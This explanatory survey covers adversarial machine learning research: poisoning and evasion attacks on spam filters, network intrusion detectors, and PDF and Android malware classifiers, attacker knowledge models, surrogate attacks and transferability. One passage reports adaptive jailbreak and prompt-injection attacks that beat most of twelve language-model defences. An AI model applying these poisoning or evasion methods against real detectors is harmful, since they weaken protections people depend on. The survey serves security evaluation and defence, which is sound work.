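The third system monitors traffic to a web server. It learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when a packet, a small unit of network data, looks unusual. Because normal traffic changes, the detector regularly retrains on recent packets, treating them as harmless. Anyone who can send packets to the server can therefore contribute training data.

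Biggio and colleagues used a one-class SVM, a variant that learns from normal examples alone. Each packet becomes a list of 256 features, one for the frequency of each possible byte value in its content. The attacker knows this feature representation and knows that the detector is a one-class classifier, but does not know the training data or the trained parameters and receives no feedback.

The attacker sends harmless packets with the same byte frequencies as the intrusion planned for later. These frequencies do not depend on the order of the bytes, so a scrambled copy of an intrusion packet has the same features as the original but cannot do any harm. After the detector has learned such packets as normal, it is more likely to let the real intrusion through. The Berkeley group's watch advertisement example also relied on features that do not depend on order.

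The researchers trained the detector on 20,000 normal packets from one day, then tested it on 20,000 normal packets from the next day and 205 malicious packets from known intrusions. They compared two values of γ, a setting that determines how far each training packet's influence extends through the feature space, with larger values giving a shorter reach. Without poison, the detector with γ = 0.5 did slightly better than the one with γ = 0.01, so it would have looked like the better choice in an ordinary test. With about 1% poison, or roughly 200 packets added to the 20,000, the detector with γ = 0.5 already did worse. The detector with γ = 0.01 performed almost as before until poison made up more than 30% of the training data, and then declined only slightly.

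The researchers attributed the difference to the way an SVM with a large γ forms a separate peak around each training packet. A few poisoned packets in an otherwise empty region can therefore make that region look normal. With a small γ, the function is smoother and gives much lower values where the poisoned packets lie. They recommended the smaller γ, although it slightly reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

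Unlike the 2012 attacker, the attacker on the network calculates nothing from the target's model and needs no surrogate model. This attacker needs to know the features and the intrusion to be used later, which the attacker chooses. The 2014 framework therefore covered from the start poisoning that requires little knowledge and no optimization against a model. Later studies of backdoors make it necessary to describe poisoned web text as well, and an evaluator can do so in the same terms.

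The example also shows that the framework's "optimal" strategy need not be calculated. The researchers reasoned intuitively that matching the byte frequencies would bring the learned picture of normal traffic as close as possible to the intrusions, but they did not prove that no other poison would do better. A different attack might have damaged the detector with γ = 0.01 at well below 30%, so its flat curve is evidence of resistance only to this attack.

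The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The poison had exactly the same feature values as the intrusions in the test set, and the researchers altered the numbers directly, without building real packets. An attacker who later had to modify the intrusion might gain less. The researchers also compared only two values of γ, chosen to illustrate the problem clearly.

In another application, Roli and colleagues compared two levels of knowledge in a poisoning attack on a face recognition system. The system stores the average of five images of each user and replaces old images with new ones that match closely. The attacker shows the camera a series of printed faces that gradually turn the victim's stored average into the attacker's own face. A fully informed attacker knows the stored average and the system's thresholds. A less informed one starts with a similar enough photograph of the victim,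 perhaps from a social network. The paper plots results for only one pair of attacker and victim. Both versions of the attack worked for that pair, but full knowledge reduced the number of fake faces required. The attacker had a high chance of being accepted about halfway through the series.

### Limits of the framework

Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that their results depend on the data. A security evaluation curve shows how one classifier performed on one set of emails, scores or packets, and the curve may differ on another set, as later poisoning tests on linear SVMs confirmed. A mathematical analysis like Laskov and Kloft's can give firm bounds, but it requires a complete formal description of the problem and the attacker, which is hard to produce for a real application.

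They also acknowledged that the framework gives only high-level guidance. It requires evaluators to specify which features an attacker can change, but it cannot determine this for a particular system. For a spam filter, someone has to find out how many words a spammer can alter before the advertisement stops working. Two evaluators could follow every step and reach opposite conclusions because they made different assumptions about what the attacker can change. The framework accommodated a perfect fake fingerprint as well as a realistic one, and only measurements on real fakes showed that the perfect one was unrealistic.

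The framework covers attacks that manipulate data, and Roli and colleagues exclude attacks on physical equipment such as sensors. It also does not provide a defence. Biggio and colleagues reported encouraging early results from adding simulated attack samples to the training data to try to make a classifier more robust, but they treated the design of secure classifiers as a separate problem.

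## 2013 to 2017: Perfect knowledge as the worst case, limited knowledge through a surrogate

In their 2013 paper on evasion, Biggio and colleagues defined a perfect-knowledge attacker and a limited-knowledge attacker and tested both against the same detectors of malicious files.

### The two scenarios

The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the feature space, the type of classifier and the trained model. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the feature space and the type of classifier, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, such as recorded network traffic or emails from another source, and trains a surrogate model on it.

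If the target gives feedback, the attacker can submit the collected samples to it and train the surrogate on its answers instead of the true labels. The surrogate then learns to copy the target, including its mistakes. Biggio and colleagues pointed out in the 2014 chapter that an attacker can get this feedback from a spam filter with only an email account that the filter protects.

Both attackers try to solve the same problem:

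x* = arg min ĝ(x), over all x with d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here x⁰ is the original malicious sample, x is an altered version, d measures the difference between them, and d_max is the largest difference allowed. A lower score means the sample looks more legitimate. ĝ is the attacker's estimate of the target's score, g. The limited-knowledge attacker uses the surrogate's score as this estimate, while the perfect-knowledge attacker uses g itself.

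An attack can succeed even when the surrogate's estimates are imperfect. In the example spam filter, the weights of "prize" and "invoice" are 2 and −1.5, and an email containing only "prize" scores 1. Suppose a surrogate estimates the weights as 1.6 and −1.9, and the spammer may make one change. By these estimates, adding "invoice" lowers the score more than disguising "prize", so the spammer adds "invoice". The real score falls to −0.5, and the email reaches the inbox, although disguising "prize" would have lowered the score further, to −1.

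A surrogate is least reliable in regions of the feature space where the attacker has little data. The researchers therefore also tested a version of the attack with a second term, which they called mimicry:

F(x) = ĝ(x) − λ · q(x)

The attacker now minimizes F instead of ĝ. The function q(x) estimates the density of known legitimate samples around x, and λ sets the weight of this estimate. The extra term steers the search towards samples that resemble legitimate ones, which usually requires more changes.

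### The experiment on PDF files

The PDF experiment represented each file by how many times each of about 100 keywords occurred in its structure, with each count capped at 100. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file but could not remove any. The researchers took 500 malicious PDFs from a malware collection and 500 harmless ones from the web, and split them randomly into equal training and test sets. They did this five times and averaged the results.

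The targets were linear SVMs, SVMs with a curved boundary, and small neural networks, which pass the features through a layer of intermediate units before computing a score. The researchers measured the share of malicious files that each detector missed when its threshold was set to block 0.5% of harmless files, or about one harmless file per test set. For the limited-knowledge attacker, they drew 100 files from the test set, a fifth as many as in the training set, and labeled them using the target. They trained five surrogates this way for each target.

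An attacker with perfect knowledge could nearly always get a malicious file past a linear SVM by adding five to ten keywords. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reached the maximum, then moved on to the next. Evading the SVMs with a curved boundary took somewhat more added keywords. The attacker with limited knowledge succeeded only slightly less often.

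Keeping the model and the training data secret therefore gave these detectors very little protection. The conditions did favour the attacker, who knew every feature and whose 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training data. An attacker who had to find PDFs elsewhere might have built a worse copy. But the attacker did not need the target's feedback. Surrogates trained on the true labels did about as well, because the targets had labelled almost all the test files correctly. Nor did the attacker need to know the targets' settings, since the SVM surrogates used fixed settings while the targets' varied.

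### From two attackers to a scale

In the 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues divided limited knowledge into two cases, depending on whether the attacker can query the target. They also mentioned attackers who know only some of the features or do not know the learning algorithm. A system that is safe only from such attackers relies on secrets that the designer may be unable to keep, which security engineers call security through obscurity.

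In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) tested attackers with several levels of knowledge against Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear SVM. Drebin's features record whether an app contains certain elements, such as a network address or a permission request. The researchers wrote the attacker's knowledge as a list, given here in slightly different notation as θ = (T, X, f), where T is the training data, X the feature set and f the trained classifier. A hat marks an item the attacker can only estimate, and a missing item is one the attacker does not use.

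| Scenario | Knowledge | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Zero effort | | Leaves the malware unchanged |
| Obfuscation | | Runs the app through a commercial tool that disguises program code |
| Mimicry | (T̂, X) | Makes the malware's features resemble those of harmless apps |
| Limited knowledge | (T̂, X, f̂) | Trains a surrogate and attacks it |
| Perfect knowledge | (T, X, f) | Attacks the real classifier |

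The mimicry attacker estimates each feature's weight separately, without training a surrogate, by subtracting the feature's frequency in harmless apps from its frequency in malicious ones. If 5% of malicious apps and 25% of harmless apps request a certain permission, the estimated weight is −0.2, and adding the request should make an app look more harmless.

The researchers averaged their results over ten runs, each with 30,000 apps for training and another 30,000 for the attacker's estimates. They set the detectors to block 1% of harmless apps. Obfuscation changed a great deal of code, but detection never fell below 90%. With perfect knowledge, changing two features reduced Drebin's detection rate to 60%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the obfuscated malware came from a different collection and the researchers simulated the other attacks on lists of features instead of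 working apps. Even so, two changes chosen with perfect knowledge lowered detection far more than extensive obfuscation did without any knowledge of the detector. Mimicry also lowered detection less than the two attacks that used a classifier.

Biggio and Roli later refined the notation by listing the learning algorithm and the trained parameters separately. Their scale runs from white-box through grey-box to black-box attacks:

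| Setting | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (grey-box) | Estimated | Known | Known | Estimated |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (grey-box) | Estimated | Known | Estimated | Estimated |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated |

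They considered the name "zero knowledge" misleading because even this attacker knows something about the system, so the bottom row contains estimates instead of being left blank. Anyone who attacks a classifier of animal pictures knows that its designer trained it on animal pictures and that its inputs are pixels. An attacker who inserts code that never runs into a malicious program must at least know that the detector analyzes code, because the change would not affect a detector that only monitors running programs.

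### Kerckhoffs' principle and security by design

The usual argument for testing against a fully informed attacker starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883. In modern cryptography, designers assume that everyone knows how a cipher works and keep only the key secret. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) applied the principle to learning systems and so assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. It also assumed that the attacker knows the trained model exactly throughout the attack, because an attacker who records traffic to the protected application gets roughly the same data as the detector.

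The second step does not follow from Kerckhoffs' principle, which allows a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defence with such a key. The assumed attacker knows the system's architecture and the training data and can observe the classifier's outputs, but does not have the key. The principle, strictly applied, leads to a grey-box test. To justify a white-box test, an evaluator also has to argue that the trained parameters would make a poor key.

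*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against evasion, gives two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. New random numbers drawn for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

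Trained parameters make a poor secret on both counts. Retraining on similar data is likely to produce a similar model, and in the PDF experiment 100 labelled files were enough to make a useful copy. The designer can improve the secret somewhat by retraining often and varying how the training data are collected, as Demontis and colleagues suggested, so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

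Security by design means building a system to be safe from the start, without relying on secrets that the designer cannot justify. The Android study used a perfect-knowledge test for this purpose. Demontis and colleagues set upper and lower limits on an SVM's weights so that it would not depend on a few features. They chose the limits by simulating a fully informed attacker and weighing detection under attack against ordinary accuracy. The largest weight in the resulting detector averaged 0.5, compared with about 2.5 in the original, so a single change could lower the score by much less. The attacker had to change 15 features instead of two to reduce detection to 60%. Without an attack, the new detector was only slightly less accurate than the best one tested.

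### Does the test give an upper bound?

Demontis and colleagues thought a real attacker was unlikely to learn the trained parameters. They tested perfect knowledge because they believed it gives an upper bound on the damage. The best possible attack does give that bound, but the attack they tested may not. The same caveat applies to the 2012 poisoning attack.

Let V(θ) be the greatest damage that an attacker with knowledge θ can do to the target. An attacker who learns something more can always ignore it and carry out the old attack. Extra knowledge therefore never lowers V, provided that the attacker's goal and capability stay the same:

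V(perfect) ≥ V(limited)

An evaluator cannot usually compute V. A few hundred random samples are enough to estimate a classifier's average error, but to find the worst case the evaluator has to search through all the changes that the attacker could make. Carlini and colleagues note that an exact search is usually intractable. The evaluator runs a particular search method instead and measures the damage M, which can be smaller than V:

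V(perfect) ≥ M(perfect)

Neither inequality implies that M(perfect) is at least as large as V(limited). Suppose the best fully informed attack would get 80% of malicious files past a detector and the best limited-knowledge attack 60%, but the evaluator's search finds an attack that succeeds with only 40%. Anyone who treats 40% as the upper bound will underestimate even the limited-knowledge attacker.

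The neural networks in the PDF experiment were an example of this. Against the attack without mimicry, they seemed much more robust than the SVMs, even when the attacker had perfect knowledge. But their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term, without changing the networks or the attacker's knowledge, the search left the flat regions and many more files evaded detection.

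Biggio and Roli describe a similar mistake about another PDF detector. In 2013 its designers, Šrndić and Laskov, tried the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of against an SVM with a curved boundary. It worked for only 0.025% of malicious files, and they supposed the curved boundary was the reason. But their strategy was suited to linear classifiers. They later used the gradient attack from the 2013 evasion paper and found that detectors with curved boundaries were vulnerable too.

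In the 2014 test of linear spam filters, the search was sure to find the best attack, so the measured damage (M) equalled the worst possible damage (V). For most other models, the search can miss the best attack, so a perfect-knowledge test gives only a lower bound on the worst damage. Biggio and Roli write of "empirical upper bounds", which is accurate only if the search comes close to the best attack.

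*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines robustness as the share of attacks that a model withstands. It treats measured robustness to white-box attacks as an upper bound on robustness in the true worst case, because the search may have missed something, and as a conservative lower bound on robustness to less informed attackers. The lower bound also depends on a good search. Some defences distort a model's gradients, which stops a gradient attack without removing the inputs that fool the model. An attacker who uses a surrogate may then do better than one who uses the real model's gradients. Studies of poisoning from 2017 onward also found cases where the surrogate attack did more damage.

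Evaluators can narrow the gap by using several attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends taking the most successful attack for each input and averaging the results. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 60 of 100 images, another fools it on 50, and at least one of them succeeds on 80. The classifier's accuracy is then 20%, compared with 40% under the first attack alone, and a third attack might lower it further.

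### The case against assuming perfect knowledge

A fully informed attacker may not exist, and a designer who prepares for one may sacrifice accuracy needlessly or reject a defence that would stop most real attackers. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, criticizes researchers who demand white-box tests for not justifying the assumption that the attacker is fully informed. It compares this attacker to an insider. Organizations have other ways to prevent and detect insider threats, so the review recommends testing the attacker against those measures and the classifier's defence together.

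The PDF experiment answers part of this objection. Its limited-knowledge attacker was an outsider with 100 files and did nearly as much damage as an insider could have done with the same method. If that result is typical, it matters little whether anyone can steal the model. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, doubt that surrogates are such a threat in practice. Earlier studies had measured the percentage of altered inputs that fool a target, but they argue that an attacker with no access to the target cannot predict whether a particular input will work. This matters to an attacker who faces serious consequences for a failed attempt, such as an impostor at a guarded door, but less to a spammer who sends a million emails and cares about the percentage that succeed.

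Preparing for the worst case did not misdirect the defence in the Android study. The SVM with limited weights generally did better than the original against obfuscation, where the attacker knew nothing about the detector. In biometrics, however, a fusion rule designed to withstand perfect fakes did worse than the ordinary rule against actual fake fingerprints. That rule overestimated the attacker's capability rather than knowledge, but a defence that overestimates knowledge could fail in the same way, so the Android result is encouraging but not conclusive.

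Carlini and colleagues defend white-box testing on the grounds that robustness to a fully informed attacker implies robustness to a less informed one, but not the reverse. They also accept that the right test depends on its purpose. An evaluation of a spam detector whose attackers cannot access the model should look very different from a test of the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision. For the spam detector, it is probably best to test both levels of knowledge. If the limited-knowledge attacker does much less damage, secrecy is protecting the system, and the designer has to ask how long that protection will last. Later field studies of real attackers are more useful than simulations for answering that question.

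### Assuming that the attacker knows the defence

Later evaluators emphasised knowledge of the defence more, which the 2013 scenarios did not list separately. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defender has fully specified the defence. The attacker may use everything known about the defence and is limited only by the attacker model. If the defender changes the defence after the test, the evaluator needs a new attack.

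Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They call this attacker "zero-knowledge", a term Biggio and Roli used differently. In their view, a defence that withstands this attacker has met only the bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner had tested defences against such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some failed even then. They later regretted not making this explicit and discourage others from citing the paper to justify such tests.

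An attacker can know how a defence works without knowing the model's trained parameters. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 defences of language models against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around the developer's restrictions, and prompt injections, in which somebody else tries to redirect the model through text it processes. Their attackers adapt to the defence and have ample computing power, but their access to the model varies. Some see its parameters, some see its outputs and their probabilities, and some see only the text it produces.

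The original tests of most of the 12 defences found attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The earlier tests had often reused a fixed list of known attacks, or general search methods with little computing power. The new attackers therefore had more knowledge and more persistence, and the comparison does not separate their effects. Persistence may have mattered more for defences that only add instructions to the model's prompt, since the researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the defence.

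The study also shows that a white-box test of a language model can fall far short of the worst case. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable, because text consists of separate tokens and a small change in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. They generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text and do not need the model's parameters. In a competition they held with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario used for comparison, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. An evaluator who uses only a gradient method with full access to a language model may measure less damage than a person can do through the ordinary interface.

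Researchers still use surrogates to study attackers with no access to the target. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the attacker has full access to a surrogate image system but none to the target, so it cannot adapt the attack to the target's responses. Both systems contain a defensive component, such as a purifier that cleans an image before the classifier sees it. Attacks developed on the surrogate worked well on the target only when the two systems' defensive components were sensitive to similar changes. When the surrogate used a weak purifier and the target used a stronger one, few of the attacks worked on the target.

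## 2017 to 2019: Poison made against one model and used on another

In the 2013 PDF experiment, evasion attacks computed on a surrogate worked almost as well as attacks computed on the target. Poisoning might not transfer as well, because a poisoned example affects a model only through training, and the same example may affect two learning algorithms differently. Biggio and colleagues had left this question open, and three studies from 2017 to 2019 examined it. The studies found that poison often transfers between simple models and sometimes does more damage than poison computed on the target. But an attacker who does not know the target's features can fail almost completely.

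### Computing poison for neural networks

In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) first needed a way to compute poison for more kinds of model. Attacks like the one from 2012 differentiated an equation that the parameters satisfy when training reaches its optimum, which shows how the trained parameters will change if the poisoned example is changed. Neural networks have too many parameters for this method, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of parameters and its memory use with the square. Developers also often stop training neural networks before they reach an optimum, so the equation does not hold.

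The back-gradient method instead traces a poisoned example's effect through the training steps. A network learns by repeating a small update, and each update depends on the training data and the parameters from the previous one. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and each step moves it a tenth of the way towards the value x of a poisoned example. If w starts at w₀, it is 0.9w₀ + 0.1x after one step and 0.81w₀ + 0.19x after two. Raising x by 1 therefore raises w by 0.19 after two steps.

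The method does this calculation for all the parameters of a network, working back from the last training step to the first. It needs the parameter values at every step, but storing them all would take too much memory, so it recomputes them by running the updates in reverse. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and the attacker can save more time by simulating a shorter training run.

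The researchers also extended poisoning to problems with more than two classes, where an attacker may want errors of any kind or one particular error. They tested both goals on a logistic classifier trained on 1,000 images to recognize all ten digits. Poison making up less than 6% of the data almost doubled the overall error. When the attacker wanted the classifier to misclassify 8s as 3s, less than 4% poison raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%, while the error on 3s rose only slightly.

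### The first transfer tests

For the transfer tests, Muñoz-González's group used 4,601 emails and 1,079 programs, about half of them ransomware. They compared logistic regression, an older linear classifier called Adaline, and a small neural network with ten hidden units. Each model trained on 100 examples plus up to 20 added by the attacker. An attacker with perfect knowledge who controlled 15% of the training emails could raise the linear classifiers' error to as much as 30% and the network's to 25%.

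Poison computed on one linear classifier did about as much damage to the other as to the one it was computed on. It did less damage to the neural network, but the effect was still noticeable. Poison computed on the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers.

The attacker in these tests knew everything except the learning algorithm, and trained the surrogate on the target's own 100 examples. The tests therefore did not show whether an attacker could use similar data in place of the target's training data, which was the question from 2012.

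Muñoz-González and colleagues also attacked a larger network, mostly without success. It was a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with more than 450,000 parameters. They trained it on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6, and the attacker added ten poisoned images. Even with perfect knowledge, the attack did not raise the network's error significantly, whereas the same number of poisoned images raised a logistic classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. Poison computed on the logistic classifier had no effect on the network, and poison computed on the network did no more damage to the logistic classifier than random label flips. Larger amounts of poison might have worked, since ten images are less than 1% of the training data. The researchers repeated the test on only five random splits and called for a more systematic study.

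### FAIL: four limits on an attacker

Real attackers may know the learning algorithm and lack something else. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, pointed out that security companies often keep features secret instead of algorithms. A malware detector may use a well-known architecture but also draw on reputation scores that only the company can see. Their attacker model, FAIL, grades an attacker on four dimensions:

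- Features: which of the target's features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: which learning algorithm the attacker uses to compute the attack, and how close it is to the target's.
- Instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

An attacker may know a feature but have no leverage over it. For example, someone who posts tweets about a software flaw can look up the flaw's official severity score but cannot change it. None of the four dimensions was entirely new, since the 2014 framework already listed features, algorithm and training data under knowledge and treated the features an attacker can change as part of capability. Suciu and colleagues added experiments that varied the dimensions one at a time, so an evaluator could compare their effects.

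StingRay is an integrity poisoning attack designed to make the finished model misclassify one chosen input. The attacker takes ordinary examples that already have the desired label and gives each a few features of the chosen input, without altering that input or controlling any labels. In the malware test, each poisoned app was a harmless app with ten features added from the chosen malicious app. A single poisoned app has little effect, but together they teach the classifier to associate those features with harmless apps.

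The 2012 attack relied on the unrealistic assumption that the attacker controlled the labels, so the researchers checked whether their poisoned apps would keep the right label. They built working Android apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs and had supplied the labels for the original data. Of 11,847 modified apps whose originals were judged harmless, 89% were also judged harmless.

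### Which limits hurt the attacker most

The malware target was the linear SVM of the Android detector Drebin, trained on about 85,000 apps. Suciu and colleagues simulated 1,717 attacks under each condition, with at most 425 poisoned apps per attack, or 0.5% of the training data. The table shows the share of attacks that worked on the attacker's surrogate and the share that also worked on the target.

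| Limit on the attacker | Worked on the surrogate | Worked on the target |
|---|---|---|
| None (perfect knowledge) | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Uses a different algorithm or different settings | 38–42% | 33–35% |
| Has a tenth of the target's training data | 69% | 27% |
| Has only other apps, 8,514 of them | 53% | 21% |
| Has only other apps, 43,865 of them | 36% | 29% |
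| Can change only about 40% of the features | 32% | 32% |
| Can change only about 40% of the features and has a tenth of the training data | 49% | 16% |
| Can change only about 40% of the features and has a hundredth of the training data | 73% | 12% |

Hiding the features hurt the attacker by far the most. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded in only 12% of attacks, compared with 50% for a fully informed attacker. Hiding the algorithm had a much smaller effect.

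Suciu and colleagues named limited leverage as the other main obstacle, but these figures support that less clearly. Limited leverage alone reduced the success rate from 50% to 32%, about as much as a different algorithm did. Replacing the target's training data with the attacker's own sample reduced it further. With limited leverage, the success rate fell below 20% only when attackers also had few training examples.

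Two other applications provide better evidence that leverage matters. The first predicts which software flaws hackers will exploit, based on tweets and public databases of flaws. The simulated attacker had perfect knowledge but could influence only the features taken from Twitter, and succeeded in 6% of attacks. The second predicts which organizations will suffer a data breach. An attacker with little leverage over its features succeeded in 5% of attacks, and one with more leverage succeeded in 63%. Varying only the attacker's knowledge would not have revealed these differences.

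The table also shows that tests on a surrogate can greatly overstate how well an attack will work on the target. An attacker who knew 20% of the features would have expected a success rate of 79% and achieved 3%. Without access to the target, the attacker could not have discovered the gap in advance. Katzir and Elovici later described the same difficulty for evasion.

The limits made much less difference on a neural network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. StingRay succeeded for 70 of 100 chosen images with perfect knowledge, and for between 62 and 78 under the limits tested. Hiding the border of each image from the attacker had little effect, perhaps because the border shows little of the subject. The 78 came from an attacker who could change only part of each image, but with 100 images per condition, a difference of eight from the perfect-knowledge result could be chance.

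Keeping features secret is therefore a promising defence for a malware detector whose features come from different sources, but it would probably do little to protect an image classifier, whose features are pixels. Evasion does not always transfer better than poisoning. The success rate of the researchers' evasion attack on a handwritten-digit classifier fell from 80% with perfect knowledge to 10–20% when the surrogate network was slightly smaller than the target, and to 3–7% when the attacker could not see the borders of the images.

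### A definition of transferability and a bound

The FAIL experiments measured how often poison transferred but did not explain why it transfers to some models and not others. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) looked for an explanation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, which the USENIX Security Symposium published in 2019. They define the transferability of an attack as the loss it causes on the target. If the attacker moves a point from x to x + δ̂, where δ̂ is the change computed on the surrogate, the transferability is

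T = ℓ(x + δ̂)

In an evasion attack, x is the original input and ℓ is the target's loss on it. In a poisoning attack, x is the starting position of the poisoned example, and ℓ is the target's loss on clean validation data after it trains on data that include this example. A higher T means the attack transfers better.

For a small change, the loss is approximately linear:

ℓ(x + δ̂) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ̂ · ∇ℓ

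Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to x. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results. The attacker may move the point by a distance of at most ε and wants the loss to rise as much as possible. Without access to the target, the attacker uses the gradient of the surrogate's loss, ∇ℓ̂, and moves the full distance in that direction. Inserting this change into the approximation gives the rise in the target's loss, which cannot exceed a fixed limit:

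ε · (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ ≤ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a gradient. The left side is the damage from the surrogate attack, and the right side is the damage from a perfect-knowledge attack, which follows the target's own gradient. The two sides are equal when the surrogate's gradient and the target's gradient point in the same direction.

Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4) and ε is 0.5. The gradient's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so an attacker with perfect knowledge raises the loss by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If the surrogate's gradient is (4, 3), which also has a length of 5, the rise is 0.5 × (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 2.4, which is nearly as much. If the surrogate's gradient is (5, 0), the rise is 0.5 × (5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 1.5. If it is (4, −3), the rise is zero, because that gradient is at right angles to the target's. Only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters, so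 (8, 6) works exactly as well as (4, 3).

### Three measures of transferability

Demontis and colleagues derived two measures from this inequality and added a third that it does not contain. One of the two is the size of the target's gradient, ‖∇ℓ‖, which limits the damage from any attack, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. It tends to be smaller in models trained with strong regularization, a penalty that keeps the model simple. A designer can therefore reduce it before an attack, for example by choosing a small value of C in an SVM. The measure is suitable only for comparing models that use the same learning algorithm. In the evasion tests, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

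Gradient alignment is the left side of the inequality divided by the right side:

R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ · ‖∇ℓ‖)

The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In the example, it is 0.96 for the surrogate with gradient (4, 3) and 0.6 for the one with gradient (5, 0). An evaluator who has both models can compute it quickly without simulating an attack, but a real attacker cannot, because the calculation requires the target's gradient.

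The remaining measure is the variability of the surrogate's loss. The evaluator trains the surrogate on several samples of data from the same source and calculates the variance of its loss at the attack point. If three versions of the surrogate have losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the variance is about 0.007. If the losses are 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, it is about 0.43. With variance that high, a point that looks damaging on one version may be harmless on another, and perhaps on the target.

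### The poisoning experiments

The main poisoning experiment tested availability poisoning on images of the digits 8 and 9 from MNIST. Each classifier had 500 training images. The attacker used 1,000 validation images to compute the poison, and the researchers measured the final error on another 1,000. They increased the poison in steps up to 20% of the training set, or 125 added images, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

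The surrogate attacker knew the features but not the target's training data or learning algorithm, and could not query the target. The attacker trained surrogates on similar data, using linear SVMs, SVMs with a curved boundary, logistic classifiers and ridge classifiers (linear models that minimize squared errors). Each surrogate had a complex version with weak regularization and a simple version with strong regularization. The targets also included neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

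The table gives test errors at 20% poison. In the "same type" column, the surrogate uses the same algorithm and settings as the target.

| Target | No poison | Perfect knowledge | Surrogate of the same type | Most damaging surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, complex | 4% | 34% | 29% | 41% (simple ridge) |
| Linear SVM, simple | 4% | 9% | 9% | 26% (simple logistic) |
| Logistic, complex | 4% | 31% | 32% | 37% (simple logistic or ridge) |
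| Logistic, simple | 5% | 28% | 26% | 26% (same type) |
| Ridge, complex | 5% | 32% | 30% | 34% (simple ridge) |
| Ridge, simple | 5% | 32% | 30% | 31% (simple logistic) |
| Curved SVM, complex | 3% | 37% | 42% | 42% (same type) |
| Curved SVM, simple | 3% | 14% | 13% | 13% (same type) |

Attacks made using a surrogate of the same type as the target always came within five percentage points of the perfect-knowledge attack. For these classifiers, the answer to the question from 2012 is that the attacker did not need the target's training data, because similar data worked about as well.

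Demontis and colleagues concluded that the best surrogates for poisoning generally match the target's complexity. The curved SVMs fit this rule well. Poison from the complex curved SVM raised the complex target's error to 42%, and only poison from the simple curved SVM raised the simple target's error above 5%. The researchers noted an exception among the linear targets, where simple logistic and ridge surrogates did the most damage to all six, including the three complex ones. An attacker can therefore do well against a linear target without knowing its complexity, but needs better information to attack a curved SVM.

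In evasion, by contrast, simple surrogates usually transferred best whatever the target's complexity, and they still worked when trained on only a fifth as much data. The researchers attribute this to the smoother loss of simple models, which gives the attack a steadier direction. In poisoning, the loss varied little for most classifiers, so a surrogate's alignment with the target mattered more than its smoothness. With SVM surrogates, higher variability was even associated with better transfer.

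Alignment still predicted only roughly how well poison would transfer. At 10% poison, it had a correlation of 0.31 with the surrogate attack's damage relative to the perfect-knowledge attack's, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The corresponding correlation in an evasion test on Android malware was 0.69. The difference is plausible because the formula describes one small move of one point, while a poisoning attack moves many points a long way and the target retrains on all of them.

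The poison hardly affected random forests, whose error rose from 5% to at most 6%. The neural networks' error rose from 4% to at most 12%. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such flexible models can fit a few odd training examples without changing their decisions about the others. But random forests can be very vulnerable to evasion. A small change to the input images was enough to raise their error from 2% to around 50%, which is no better than guessing between two digits. One tree tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack changed the result by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028.

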